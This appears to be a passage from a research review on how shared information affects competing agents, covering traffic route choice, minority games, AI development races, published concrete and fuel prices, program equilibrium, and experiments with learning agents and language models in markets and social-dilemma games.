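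### When the same weather slows both roads

News can raise average travel time even if drivers are not averse to risk and have only two roads to choose from. Lindsey, Daniel and colleagues (2014), in *Pre-trip information and route-choice decisions with stochastic travel conditions*, find this more likely under four conditions:

- One road is much faster than the other when both are empty.
- Each additional car adds more delay than the one before.
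- Disruptions are of similar size on both roads.
- The roads tend to be disrupted on the same days.

A small example with all four features shows why. If a share x of drivers takes the short road, the trip takes 10 + sx² minutes on that road and 20 + s(1 − x)² minutes on the long road. Dry and snowy days are equally common, and s is 10 on dry days and 40 on snowy days.

| | Share on the short road, dry days | Share on the short road, snowy days | Average time |
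|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish drivers, no forecast | 70% | 70% | 22.25 |
| Selfish drivers, accurate forecast | 100% | 62.5% | 22.81 |
| Drivers minimising total time, no forecast | 57% | 57% | 20.92 |
| Drivers minimising total time, accurate forecast | 67% | 54% | 20.73 |

Selfish drivers overuse the short road in both dry and snowy weather. A dry forecast sends even more of them there and a snow forecast sends fewer, but the time lost on dry days exceeds the time saved on snowy ones, so the forecast makes them worse off overall. The short road's share of drivers changes by 37.5 percentage points between the two forecasts, three times the 12.5 points that would be best for the group. Drivers who minimise total time benefit from the same forecast.

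If snow could fall on either road separately, drivers would also learn from the forecast which road to avoid. In a companion paper with the same title, Rapoport, Gisches and colleagues (2014) tested both situations in the laboratory. Their subjects chose routes with and without information about conditions, for payoffs that depended on how well they did. The experiment supported the predictions that information raises total cost when the two roads' capacities rise and fall together, and lowers it when they vary independently.

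### Overshooting on old reports

The discussion so far assumes that drivers know how many others will take each road, but in practice they may know only how crowded the roads were a while ago. Liu and colleagues cite a 1991 warning by Ben-Akiva and others that drivers may misjudge how others will react to the same report, and that traffic may then swing back and forth.

Suppose 100 drivers choose between two identical roads, each of which takes 10 + x/10 minutes with x cars on it. If the drivers split evenly, each trip takes 15 minutes. One day the left road is reported to be slightly faster, so the next morning all 100 drivers take it. Each trip then takes 20 minutes, while the empty right road would take only 10. The following day they all switch to the right road, and each trip takes 20 minutes again.

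If only some drivers follow the report and the rest toss a coin, the followers take longer than the rest. When 20% of drivers follow it, the followers take 16 minutes and the others average 15. When half follow it, the followers take 17.5 minutes. Liu and colleagues mention a similar finding by Ben-Akiva and others (1996), that drivers who respond to short-sighted information may do worse than drivers who have none.

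How strongly drivers react to the report determines whether the swings grow or die out. Suppose the roads start with 60 and 40 cars, and the report shows a difference of 2 minutes. If the faster road attracts four cars more than an even share for each minute of difference, it gets 58 cars the next day and the other road gets about 56 the day after, so traffic settles down. If each minute attracts six extra cars, the numbers are 62 and then about 64, and the swings grow until everyone is on the same road. The threshold is five extra cars per minute of difference. Because the roads are identical, it would be best for drivers not to react at all.

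*Decision dynamics in a traffic scenario* (Wahle, Bazzan and colleagues, 2000) simulated drivers who chose a route using information that the simulated traffic produced. The information could destabilise the traffic, and it reduced overall performance although it should have helped distribute cars more efficiently. *Realizing Wardrop Equilbria with Real-Time Traffic Information* (2009) attributes the swings in such simulations to delay. A reported travel time is only as recent as the last car to finish the route, and many cars may have entered since then.

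In 2001 Lee and colleagues tried showing drivers the average speed of the cars currently on each route instead. *Prediction feedback in intelligent traffic systems* (2009) reports that this works better than travel times. A measure of how tightly the cars are bunched works better still, because random braking makes speeds erratic. *Effects of Prediction Feedback in Multi-Route Intelligent Traffic Systems* (2009) describes a further proposal to show drivers how congested each road will probably be 50 seconds later.

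*Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (2021) models the effect of delayed travel-time information when only some drivers receive it. When two streets are identical, choosing at random already spreads traffic evenly, so up-to-date information adds nothing, and delayed information reduces the traffic the streets can carry without congestion. If transparency means a short delay, as it does for Dwarakanath and colleagues, this harm comes from too little transparency. When the streets differ, random choice wastes capacity on one of them, so providing information lets the streets carry more traffic.

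People can learn not to overshoot. In the laboratory study *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, giving everyone information about past congestion made the group less efficient at first. After participants adjusted, groups in which some or all members had information did better than groups with none. Experience would not help Kelly's drivers in the same way, because each is already making the best choice. Guidance designed to reduce overreaction can also help. It raised all users' payoffs in the repeated route-choice experiments of *Volatile Decision Dynamics*.

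### The minority game

Information about a shared resource can cause crowding even when it arrives without delay. The minority game, which Challet and Zhang introduced in 1997, is the simplest model of this. An odd number of players repeatedly choose between two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. Each player wants to do what most others don't, like a driver looking for the emptier road or a diner looking for a restaurant with free tables.

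With nine players choosing between two sides, at most four can be on the less crowded side and win a round. If each tosses a coin, about 3.3 win on average. If everyone trusts and follows a public forecast of which side will be less crowded, the forecast is always wrong and nobody wins. Weather forecasts don't have this problem because the weather doesn't depend on how people respond to them.

In Challet and Zhang's version, all players see an accurate and current record of which side won recently. Each player has a few rules for choosing a side based on this record and uses whichever rule would have worked best so far. If the rules use only the last few rounds, many players end up using similar rules and choosing the same side, and fewer of them win than if they had tossed coins. If the rules use somewhat more rounds, players interpret the same record more differently, so their choices spread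 out and the group can do better than by tossing coins.

### Why being substitutes does not protect the drivers

The earlier result about substitutes concerns how agents divide their attention between public and private signals, but none of the losses on these roads occurs because agents divide it badly.

Kelly's drivers all know the exact state of the link, so they have no private signals to rely on. Sending each of them a private message about the roadworks would have the same effect as a public announcement. Their loss resembles that of the advertisers who responded to good news by taking customers from one another. It occurs only if drivers ignore the delay they cause others and that delay differs between routes. The loss from a forecast of snow or dry weather arises in the same way.

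Overshooting can happen even when agents share an objective. Drivers who all wanted to minimise total travel time would still crowd onto one road if each followed yesterday's report and forgot that the others had read it too. These drivers are not in equilibrium, so the formula for substitutes does not apply to them. If they took one another's reactions into account, they would stop following the report, as agents with substitute actions should. Players in the minority game have conflicting interests, because they cannot all be in the minority, but they do worse than players who toss coins because they fail to spread out.

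### Navigation apps

An app with current data can reduce overshooting and send drivers along different roads. But if it shows each user their own fastest route, it can still lead to the outcome in Kelly's network, because it does not make drivers consider the delay they cause. Acemoglu and colleagues warn that route guidance may make traffic worse for this reason. Better predictions may not keep traffic steady either. *The Effect of Modern Traffic Information on Braess' Paradox* (2020) reports simulations of Braess's network in which drivers switched routes more often when more of them relied on public predictions. Travel times on the routes in use were closer to equal when drivers relied on their own past trips instead.

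*Day-to-Day Dynamic Traffic Assignment with Imperfect Information, Bounded Rationality and Information Sharing* (2018) simulated drivers on the road network of Anaheim, California, who reconsidered their routes every day. The total travel cost was highest when drivers had complete information, but it was only about 0.17% above the lowest total.

Comparing app users with other drivers would not settle whether an app helps. If only one of Kelly's drivers knows that the link is clear, that driver takes 81 while the other five average 88.6, so the information appears to save 7.6. But compared with when no one knows, the driver saves only 2, and the six drivers' total time rises by 26. Wu and colleagues find that when drivers can choose freely among information services, they all have the same expected travel time in equilibrium. A comparison would then show no benefit, even if the services had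 shortened everyone's journeys.

Road closures provide some evidence from real traffic. In Seoul, traffic around the city sped up after the Cheonggye Expressway was removed, and in New York, congestion eased when 42nd Street closed for a day in 1990. But these closures changed the roads themselves, not just what drivers knew about them, and some people may have stayed home. Testing a navigation app directly would require switching its guidance on and off for a whole area on randomly chosen days and measuring everyone's travel time, including that of drivers who don't use it.

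## Rivals who can see one another's position: technology races and published prices

Agents can learn about one another as well as about their environment, including how far ahead a rival is, what it charges or what it plans to do. In a technology race, this knowledge can lead rivals to take risks that endanger all of them. Firms that learn each other's prices may gain at their customers' expense. But rivals who can read each other's plans can sometimes cooperate when they otherwise could not.

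### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first AI, on the assumption that it will be extremely powerful. Each team has a capability x, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest x − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

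A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The range µ sets how much capability matters. When µ is large, one team is usually so far ahead that cutting safety would not change who wins.

With two teams, the sum of the payoffs is on average 2 − e times the winner's safety, so together they do best with full safety, whoever is more capable. News about capabilities should therefore not change their safety, and any cut they make in response is excessive.

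Suppose first that neither team knows any capability, including its own. Both choose the same safety, and each wins half the time. A small cut of size ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth es. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when es/µ = ½, which gives

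s = µ / 2e

or full safety if this is more than 1.

If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risk. The equilibrium safety is

s = x / (1 + e)

again up to a maximum of 1.

If both capabilities are known, what matters is the gap Δ between them. When the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, which is then worth about s − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses

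s = Δ / e

or full safety if the gap is larger than e. The leader still wins, but the closer the rival is, the less safety the leader can afford.

The table applies the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues to two teams with µ = 1.5.

| Enmity e | Disaster risk if no capability is known | If each team knows its own | If both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 23% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
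| 0.75 | 0% | 43% | 42% |
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |

In every row of the table, risk is lowest when the teams know neither capability. Making both capabilities public adds 16 percentage points of risk at the lowest enmity in the table and 42 at an enmity of 0.75. At full enmity it adds only 27, because the teams then cut safety even when they know nothing. So although more conflict always makes this race more dangerous, it doesn't always increase the harm from releasing the information.

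Comparing two pairs of teams shows the effect of knowing one's rank. In both, e is 1, µ is 1.5 and the leader's capability is 1.2. The laggard's capability is 1.1 in the first pair and 0.2 in the second.

| | Risk with a close rival (1.1) | Risk with a distant rival (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| No capability known | 25% | 25% |
| Each knows its own | 40% | 40% |
| Both known | 90% | 0% |

Public knowledge of the teams' positions removes the danger when the laggard has no chance of winning, but makes it extreme when the teams are nearly level. Here µ is only moderately larger than 1, so close races are common enough that public knowledge is worse overall than ignorance.

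Whether public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge, where each team knows only its own capability, depends on enmity and µ. In the first table, public knowledge becomes riskier at an enmity of about 0.85. If µ is 3 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 16% with public knowledge and 8% with private knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues explain that a team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. As µ grows, it quickly becomes rare for both teams to be weak. A leader that can see its rival takes risks whenever the two are close, which becomes rare more slowly.

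Adding competitors raises the risk in most cases. With five teams, full enmity and µ = 1.5, the risk is 70% even when the teams know nothing, and 75% in either of the other settings.

Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that the assumption that a team does not know its own capability was close to the truth, because AI researchers knew what resources they had but not which approach would work. The assumption is less natural for companies that regularly compare their models on the same tests.

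### When luck can decide the race

In that model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They study two states racing for a dangerous military technology, and a state with score k₁ beats one with score k₂ with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

The number m measures how decisive the race is. At m = 2, a competitor with a lead of 0.1 wins 55% of the time, and at m = 10 it wins 73% of the time. As m grows without limit, the model becomes Armstrong and colleagues' model.

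Luck makes cutting safety less rewarding. In this model, two states that know they are equally capable each choose a safety of 2/(em), capped at 1, which is full safety. With full enmity (e = 1), they take no risk when m is 2 or less. At m = 10 they choose a safety of 0.2, whereas without luck they would choose zero.

Luck can reverse the comparison between public and private knowledge. In a simulation with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is riskier when m is above about 6, the level at which a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. Private knowledge is riskier below that. The danger from public knowledge arises in close races, where a little luck makes both sides much more careful. Luck changes a weak state's behaviour less when that state cannot see its rival. Knowing neither side's capability is still always at least as safe as knowing only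 one's own.

The danger also grows if the loser can cause a disaster, for instance by running risky tests before the race ends. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, so it is less cautious.

Under different assumptions, a wide gap between rivals can be more dangerous than a narrow one. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) analyses when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. It finds that the risk shared by bitter adversaries can fall when the laggard catches up. Telling such a laggard that it is far behind might not persuade it to be careful.

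Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their own model with four historical cases:

- The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that its rival was slightly ahead, and the Americans sped up their satellite programme.
- South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race with its rivals.
- Under the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, most states that know they are far behind do not try to catch up.
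- In the late 1950s the United States wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had many more long-range missiles, and built its own quickly.

The missile case fits the model less well than the paper suggests. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. According to the model, such a wide and visible gap should have slowed the race, but by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Building more missiles is also not the same as building them less safely. The cases were chosen as illustrations, so they show that the model's forces are plausible but don't test it.

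### Published prices for Danish concrete

Firms that compete on price are rivals too. Information that weakens their rivalry can help the firms and hurt everyone who buys from them.

In October 1993 Denmark's antitrust authority, the Competition Council, decided to publish the prices that individual firms actually charged for ready-mixed concrete. Until then the firms had published list prices and negotiated confidential discounts, often of more than 25%. The Council hoped that builders would use the figures to shop around.

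*Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) reports that the Council published the list price, the average price paid and the average of the five lowest prices for two grades of concrete at 18 production sites. The figures appeared roughly every quarter, about three months late. Between January and October 1994, average prices for the two grades rose by 19%, while consumer prices rose by 1.9%.

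The change was sharpest around Aarhus, Denmark. The Council released the first figures on 8 April, and prices at the four plants serving the city rose by 20–25% between April and July. Their prices had differed from the mean by up to 30%, but the differences later shrank to 2–4% and the largest discounts disappeared.

A secret discount lets a firm win a customer without starting a price war. If rivals can see the discount, they can match it, so the firm gains little by offering it. Albaek and colleagues conclude that publishing prices weakened competition. Firms could hardly have produced reliable price figures themselves, because any firm tempted to give secret discounts is also tempted to lie about them. The Council solved this problem for them by collecting the actual invoices.

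Higher demand or costs seem unlikely to explain why the firms raised their prices. Construction was recovering from a recession, and concrete production rose by almost 20% in 1994, but it remained below its 1991 level and the plants had plenty of spare capacity. Even in 1987, when production was more than 50% higher than in 1994, they had used only about 41% of their capacity. Wages and energy prices hardly moved, and the price of cement fell. Average prices for concrete of all grades also rose much less than prices for the two published grades, which is hard to explain by a general rise in demand.

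Albaek and colleagues could not check whether prices were already rising before 1994, because the Council refused to hand over its earlier price data. They also had no figures from regions where prices were not published. Prices rose less in Copenhagen and Northern Jutland, where publication had also begun. Albaek and colleagues suggest this was because the Copenhagen figures covered only half the plants and many plants in Northern Jutland had no close competitor to watch. Both explanations are reasonable, but they were proposed after the results were known.

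The Council stopped publishing in December 1996. It acknowledged that list prices and actual prices had moved closer together only because actual prices had gone up.

Much of a price rise moves money from builders to concrete firms, and the sum of payoffs falls only if the higher price also leads people to buy less concrete or build differently. But the policy failed in the Council's aim of benefiting customers.

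### Why petrol margins rose in Chile and prices fell in Germany

Published prices reach buyers as well as sellers, and the two groups use them differently. *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (Luco, 2018) models both uses together. In a simplified version, two identical petrol stations stand at opposite ends of a town, and driving from one end to the other costs t. A share φ of drivers know both prices, and the rest pick a station at random. If the stations compete, each charges t/φ above cost, so the margin falls as more drivers know the prices.

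The stations can also keep prices higher by an unspoken understanding. If one of them undercuts the other, it gains customers until the other notices, and then both go back to competing for good. Let d be the share of all future profits, valued today, that the stations earn after a price cut is noticed. The faster they notice, the larger d is. The highest margin they can sustain is then

(t/φ) × (1 + 3d) / (1 − d)

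The table uses invented numbers, with t = 10 cents per litre.

| | Drivers who know both prices | d | Highest margin (cents per litre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No publication, sellers can't watch each other | 50% | 0 | 20.0 |
| Publication, only sellers use it | 50% | 0.1 | 28.9 |
| Publication, a few more drivers use it | 60% | 0.1 | 24.1 |
| Publication, many more drivers use it | 80% | 0.1 | 18.1 |

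Publication raises the margin here unless it brings the share of informed drivers above about 72%. But if the sellers were already watching each other, the margin would start at 28.9, and every newly informed driver would lower it.

Chile required petrol stations to post their prices on a government website in 2012. It introduced the rule region by region between March and July, so Luco could compare stations already on the website with those not yet on it. Margins rose by about 9% on average. They rose by around 12% in the poorest areas and fell by about 4% in the richest.

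Luco also had data on where people were when they looked up prices on a smartphone app. Margins were lower where more people searched, as in the model. This part of the evidence is weaker, because people may search more for reasons connected with local prices, and some of the searches may have come from station managers. A driver has much less reason to study the website than a station owner does. Luco estimates that always choosing the cheapest nearby station would have saved a driver between $8 and $38 a year, while the average station earned about $27,000 more in 2013.

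Germany introduced a similar rule in 2013. Stations must report price changes in real time to the Bundeskartellamt, the German cartel office, which passes the data to apps and websites for drivers, according to its page *Market Transparency Unit for Fuels*. Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter (2023), in *Whom to Inform about Prices?*, compared German stations with French ones and found that the rule lowered petrol prices by about 2.7% and diesel prices by about 1.8%.

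German sellers had little to learn from the new data because the large oil companies already required their stations to check nearby competitors' prices several times a day. Most of the new information therefore went to drivers. Petrol prices fell more than diesel prices, which supports this explanation. Diesel drivers cover more distance and already followed prices more closely, so fewer of them were left to inform. The same stations sell both fuels, so differences between stations can't explain the gap.

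Other estimates for Germany also show declines. *Germany's Market Transparency Unit for Fuels* (Horvath) found that margins fell by 1–2 cents per litre, and *New Evidence on Price Effects of Transparency Regulations in European Fuel Markets* (Bernhardt, Breiderhoff and Dewenter, 2025) found that prices fell by 2–3 cents. But the 2025 study also found that later transparency measures raised prices in Austria, and it found no notable change in France.

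The effect can also change over time. In Germany it was strongest in the first five months, when public interest in price apps was high, and then settled at between 1% and 2%. Sellers may take much longer to learn to coordinate through published prices. Luco cites research on Perth, Australia, where petrol stations had to announce the next day's prices and took twelve years to learn to coordinate this way. A study that ends after a year or two could miss such a change.

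Hiding rivals' prices from sellers does not always restore competition. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) studies a petrol market in which one firm lost access to detailed data on rivals' prices after an antitrust settlement, while the others kept theirs. Competition became weaker. When rivals know that a firm cannot follow their prices closely, that firm has in effect committed to its own price, and the rivals can raise theirs without fearing a quick response. Being visibly uninformed was an advantage, as in the experiments on refusing information, but here customers paid higher prices as a result.

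### Plans that rivals can read

An agent that can see a rival's capability or price still has to guess what the rival will do next. If agents could instead read each other's binding plans, each could make its cooperation depend on the other's.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) analyzes this for a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Each player submits a computer program that will choose for them, and each program can read the other's code. We can use the payoffs from the guessing game after both players have learned the state, where defecting means guessing.

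Tennenholtz's program compares the two texts. It cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. The table shows what the player in each row gets against the program in each column.

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Cooperate only with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Always defect | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperate only with a copy | 4 | 1 | 3 |

If both players submit the copying program, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces a program that defects, and gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though the players' interests conflict as much as before and they will never meet again. Changing a single character in one player's program makes the other player's program defect, and this extreme sensitivity makes mutual cooperation possible.

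Readable programs make cooperation possible only if the players cannot change them after reading. A player who could read the other's program and then choose freely would still do better by defecting, whatever the program did. Being unable to change their programs lets the players commit, which the players in the guessing game could not do. Cooperation is still not guaranteed, because two players who both submit "always defect" are also in equilibrium.

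The same idea could change the AI race. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 1.1, enmity is 0.5, and both know all this. In the ordinary equilibrium, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2, which gives the leader a payoff of 0.2 and the laggard 0.1. If both chose full safety, the leader would get 1 and the laggard 0.5, but the laggard could then cut its safety to just under 0.9, win, and get almost 0.9. Now suppose each team could bind itself to full safety if the other had the same plan, and to the ordinary equilibrium otherwise. The laggard would then get only 0.1 by deviating, instead of 0.5, so it would have no reason to deviate. Letting these teams see each other's binding safety plans could therefore remove the danger created by letting them see each other's capabilities.

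With full enmity, the laggard gets nothing in either case, so it would have no reason to join a pact unless the leader offered something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines such a pact, in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries, and shows that it can sometimes be self-enforcing.

Requiring an exact copy is fragile, since two programs that behave identically but differ by a blank space would defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses mathematical logic to build programs that can cooperate without being identical and without being exploited. The basic idea is that a program cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate.

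A program can also simulate its opponent and copy what it does. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, but the loop ends if each has a small probability, say 5%, of cooperating without simulating. Both then always cooperate. A program that always defects against this strategy gets an average of 1.15, less than it would get by cooperating. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) shows that programs of this type can support many outcomes, but not all those in Tennenholtz's theorem unless they share a source of random numbers.

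It is hard to prove what a modern AI system will do, even with access to its code or the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. *Similarity-Based Cooperative Equilibrium* (2023) describes full transparency as often unrealistic and examines cooperation based on how similar the agents are.

Cooperation between the agents may also harm everyone else. Tennenholtz proves that readable programs can support any achievable combination of payoffs in which each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on them. The result applies to pricing as well as to safety. Two concrete producers could submit programs that charge the monopoly price if the other's program is identical and start a price war otherwise. They would not need a history of dealing with each other, or a public authority to publish their discounts.

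## Experiments with artificial agents

With artificial agents, researchers can repeat one situation many times and change only what the agents see. This was impossible when Denmark published its concrete prices, because nobody could rerun the same year without publishing them. Dwarakanath and colleagues, whose 2024 paper contains the claim about sensitivity to released information, ran such experiments in a simulated stock market.

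### A stock market with delayed trade reports

The model is a partially observable stochastic game, in which the state of the world changes from step to step, partly by chance and partly through the players' actions. Each player sees only some of the state before acting and tries to collect as much reward as possible over the game.

Here a game is one trading day of 390 minutes, and two players can place orders every minute. One is a market maker, a firm that must always offer both to buy and to sell. It chooses only how far from the current price to place its two offers. If the stock trades at 10,000.5 cents and the market maker chooses a distance of 1.5 cents, it offers to buy at 9,999 and sell at 10,002, and it earns 3 cents if both offers are accepted.

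The other player is a principal trader, a firm that trades with its own money. Each minute it can buy, sell or do nothing, and it also chooses how far from the current price to place its order. Each player's reward is the change in the value of its own cash and shares. They share the market with 24 background traders that follow fixed rules. Twenty of these trade at random, and the other four follow recent price movements or an outside estimate of the stock's value.

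The players always see the current offers, recent price changes and their own holdings. They see the prices and volumes of completed trades only after a delay δ, which the experiment varies from 0 to 390 minutes. For each delay, both players learned a strategy by proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning method. The players repeated the game many times, and the method shifted their strategies in small steps towards actions that earned more. Dwarakanath and colleagues then tested the finished strategies over 500 days.

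With shorter delays, the principal trader earned more and the market maker earned less. Both players also placed their offers closer to the current price, and the trader sat out fewer minutes. The trader's offers were always closer to the current price than the market maker's. Welfare, measured as average profit times equality, was highest at a delay of 300 minutes. The paper concludes that partial transparency is best in this market.

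The study also estimates how much each kind of data influenced the trader's choice to buy, sell or wait. Without a delay, the volume of completed trades was the fourth most influential input. With a 180-minute delay, it had less influence, and the trader relied more on the volume of current offers. This is the closest the study comes to measuring how strongly the trader responds to released information. But a trader without rivals would also rely more on fresh data than old data, so the result isn't evidence about the effect of conflict.

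### Whose profits count as welfare

The welfare measure covers only the two learning players, not the 24 background traders, who pay more to trade when the gap between buying and selling prices widens.

Apart from any fees and changes in the value of shares that traders already owned in the morning, the profits of all 26 traders add up to zero at every delay. So if the two players together earn more, the background traders must lose more. The table uses invented profits and the version of the measure that equals the square root of the product of the two players' profits.

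| | No delay | Long delay |
|---|---|---|
| Market maker | 8 | 12 |
| Principal trader | 4 | 3 |
| Background traders together | −12 | −15 |
| Welfare of the two players | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Sum of all profits | 0 | 0 |

Measured welfare rises with the delay, although the background traders lose more and the total stays the same. Something similar probably happened in the experiment. According to the paper, the two players' rewards differ in scale because the market maker places two orders at a time, which suggests that the market maker earned more. If so, longer delays made the two players' profits less equal, and measured welfare could rise only because their average profit rose at the background traders' expense. Those traders were probably best off with no delay, when both players quoted closest to the current price.

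The evidence for a peak at 300 minutes is also weaker than it looks. With that delay, the day's first trades become visible at 2:30 p.m., 90 minutes before the market closes. Even under the best setting for partial transparency, then, players see no trades from that day until more than three quarters of it has passed. At 390 minutes, they never see any. Results there depart from the general trend, which Dwarakanath and colleagues attribute to this large change in what players can observe. Since welfare rises all the way to 300 minutes, the evidence for a peak appears to rest on the 390-minute setting, which hides the day's trades completely instead of just delaying them longer. Tests at 330 and 360 minutes would show whether welfare starts to fall while players can still see some of those trades.

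The paper attributes the players' different results to their freedom to act. In its theory, the freer player can do everything the constrained player can, and more. In the experiment, however, the principal trader could not offer to buy and sell at the same time, so it could not have copied the market maker even if that had been more profitable. The experiment therefore compares two different roles. Both players also receive the trade data at the same moment, so the market maker may have lost money because it could not act on the data, or because its rival used the data to quote better prices and take its customers. Giving the data to only one player at a time would help separate these explanations.

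The two players compete for the same business at every delay, so the experiment has no teammates for comparison. A further experiment could add them by letting each player count a share of the other's profit as its own, and training new pairs at each delay for several sizes of share.

### Agents that can watch one another

None of the recent experiments with learning agents or language models varies both the information and the agents' goals while keeping everything else the same. Ilami and Heydari come closest, varying how much agents could observe in six different games, three in which individual and group goals roughly agree and three in which they conflict.

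Ten copies of a small language model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, played each game for 20 rounds. After every round, each agent received an anonymous summary of the group's result. The experimenters could also add links, each of which let one agent see another's past actions. At the maximum of 90 links, every agent could see the past actions of all the others.

- In the exploration game, an agent takes a known reward of 10 or pays 8 to try an option that turns out to be worth 24.
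- In the sum game, the agents' numbers have to add up to a hidden target.
- In the stag hunt, each agent gets 20 if all ten join the hunt, but an agent that hunts when others don't gets nothing. Staying out pays a safe 12.
- In the public-goods game, each agent has 20 tokens. A token paid into the common pool returns 0.5 to its owner and 5 to the whole group.
- A variant of that game pays nothing until total contributions pass a hidden threshold.
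- In the bar game, going out pays 10 if at most six agents go and −2 if more do. Staying home pays 1.

The table gives the group's total payoff over all rounds, with later rounds counting slightly less. In the sum game, the score is minus the distance from the target. The last column shows how strongly agents moved towards the actions they had observed. A value of 0.5 means that when the average of the observed agents' last actions was one unit higher, an agent raised its next action by half a unit.

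| Game | Goals | Payoff with no links | Payoff with all links | Response to observed agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | agree | 1,823 | 2,031 | 0.16 |
| Sum | agree | −8,640 | −5,665 | 0.49 |
| Stag hunt | agree | 2,082 | 2,408 | 0.66 |
| Public goods | conflict | 9,299 | 5,514 | 0.38 |
| Public goods with threshold | conflict | 3,628 | 2,793 | 0.49 |
| Bar | conflict | 192 | 125 | −0.10 |

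More information helped the group in the first two games and harmed it in the last three. In the stag hunt, the agents already did well without links, and the trend was not statistically significant.

The response column follows a different pattern. The agents responded most strongly in the stag hunt, where they all want the same outcome. The minus sign means that agents in the bar game avoided what they had seen others do. If we ignore the sign, the average response was 0.44 where goals agree and 0.32 where they conflict. Conflict determined whether the response did harm, but it didn't make the response stronger. This fits Weller's older worry about harm better than the 2024 sentence about sensitivity.

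Judging from the payoffs, agents in the public-goods game contributed about 13 of their 20 tokens when they saw no one else's actions and about 6 when they saw everyone's. Keeping a token pays more in the current round whatever the others do, so seeing their actions gives an agent no new reason to keep it. According to Ilami and Heydari, the agents copied one another's low contributions. In the bar game with all agents linked, the group earned slightly less than the 128 it would have earned if everyone had stayed at home every night. Perfect coordination would have yielded about 820.

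In the threshold game, payoffs fell to 3,057 with 40 links, recovered to about 3,570, and then dropped to 2,793 when every agent could observe all the others, so the harm did not grow steadily with the number of links. Ilami and Heydari suggest that observation spreads free-riding but also helps agents reach the threshold together.

In the public-goods game, the group's earnings also depended on who watched whom. With 40 links, the group earned 8,870 when a few widely connected agents linked the rest, but 6,189 when the links formed two tight clusters with a narrow bridge between them. The proposed reason is that low contributions took hold separately in each cluster. The arrangement made no clear difference in the sum game or the stag hunt.

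Changing the game changes the actions, payoffs and feedback as well as the conflict, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of conflict. The designers also adjusted each game in short trial runs until information could make a difference. With only three games in each group, even a perfect split between the groups would occur by chance one time in twenty.

### Traders that know each other's limits

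Stronger models can also do worse with more information. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in several kinds of trade. They told every agent to maximise its own gain and varied what each agent knew about the others.

In the auction, three buyers and three sellers each submit one price at the same time. The auction matches the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest bid with the second-lowest, and so on. A pair trades at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. Agents always know their own value or cost. With rankings, they also learn which buyers value the good most and which sellers have the lowest costs. With full disclosure, they learn everyone's exact values and costs.

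| Model playing all six roles | Share of possible gains with rankings | Share of possible gains with exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

Full disclosure reduced total gains for nine of the ten models. Sellers set their asking prices further above their costs, and most buyers offered less relative to their values. The auction still paired the right buyers and sellers, but in many pairs the buyer now offered less than the seller asked.

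Suppose a buyer values the good at 80 and the seller's cost is 40. If both name the same price between 40 and 80, neither can gain by changing it, so each of these prices is an equilibrium. Knowing both figures, each side can work out the worst price the other would accept, but not the price the other will name. If the buyer bids 50 and the seller asks 70, there is no trade and they lose a possible joint gain of 40. Both want to trade and disagree only about the price, so the loss comes from both conflict and a failure to coordinate.

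In their 2025 report on risks from many interacting AI systems, Hammond and colleagues describe how too little information can also prevent a deal. An agent that doesn't know the other side's limit has to weigh a better price against the risk of a refusal, and sometimes both sides ask for too much. They warn that more capable AI won't necessarily solve this, because the problem comes from incentives. As their explanation would predict, revealing everyone's limits in the auctions helped several models, including GPT-6 Sol, complete more trades when the least profitable trade offered little gain. But when even that trade offered a large gain, nine of the ten models completed fewer trades with full disclosure, and the tenth showed no change.

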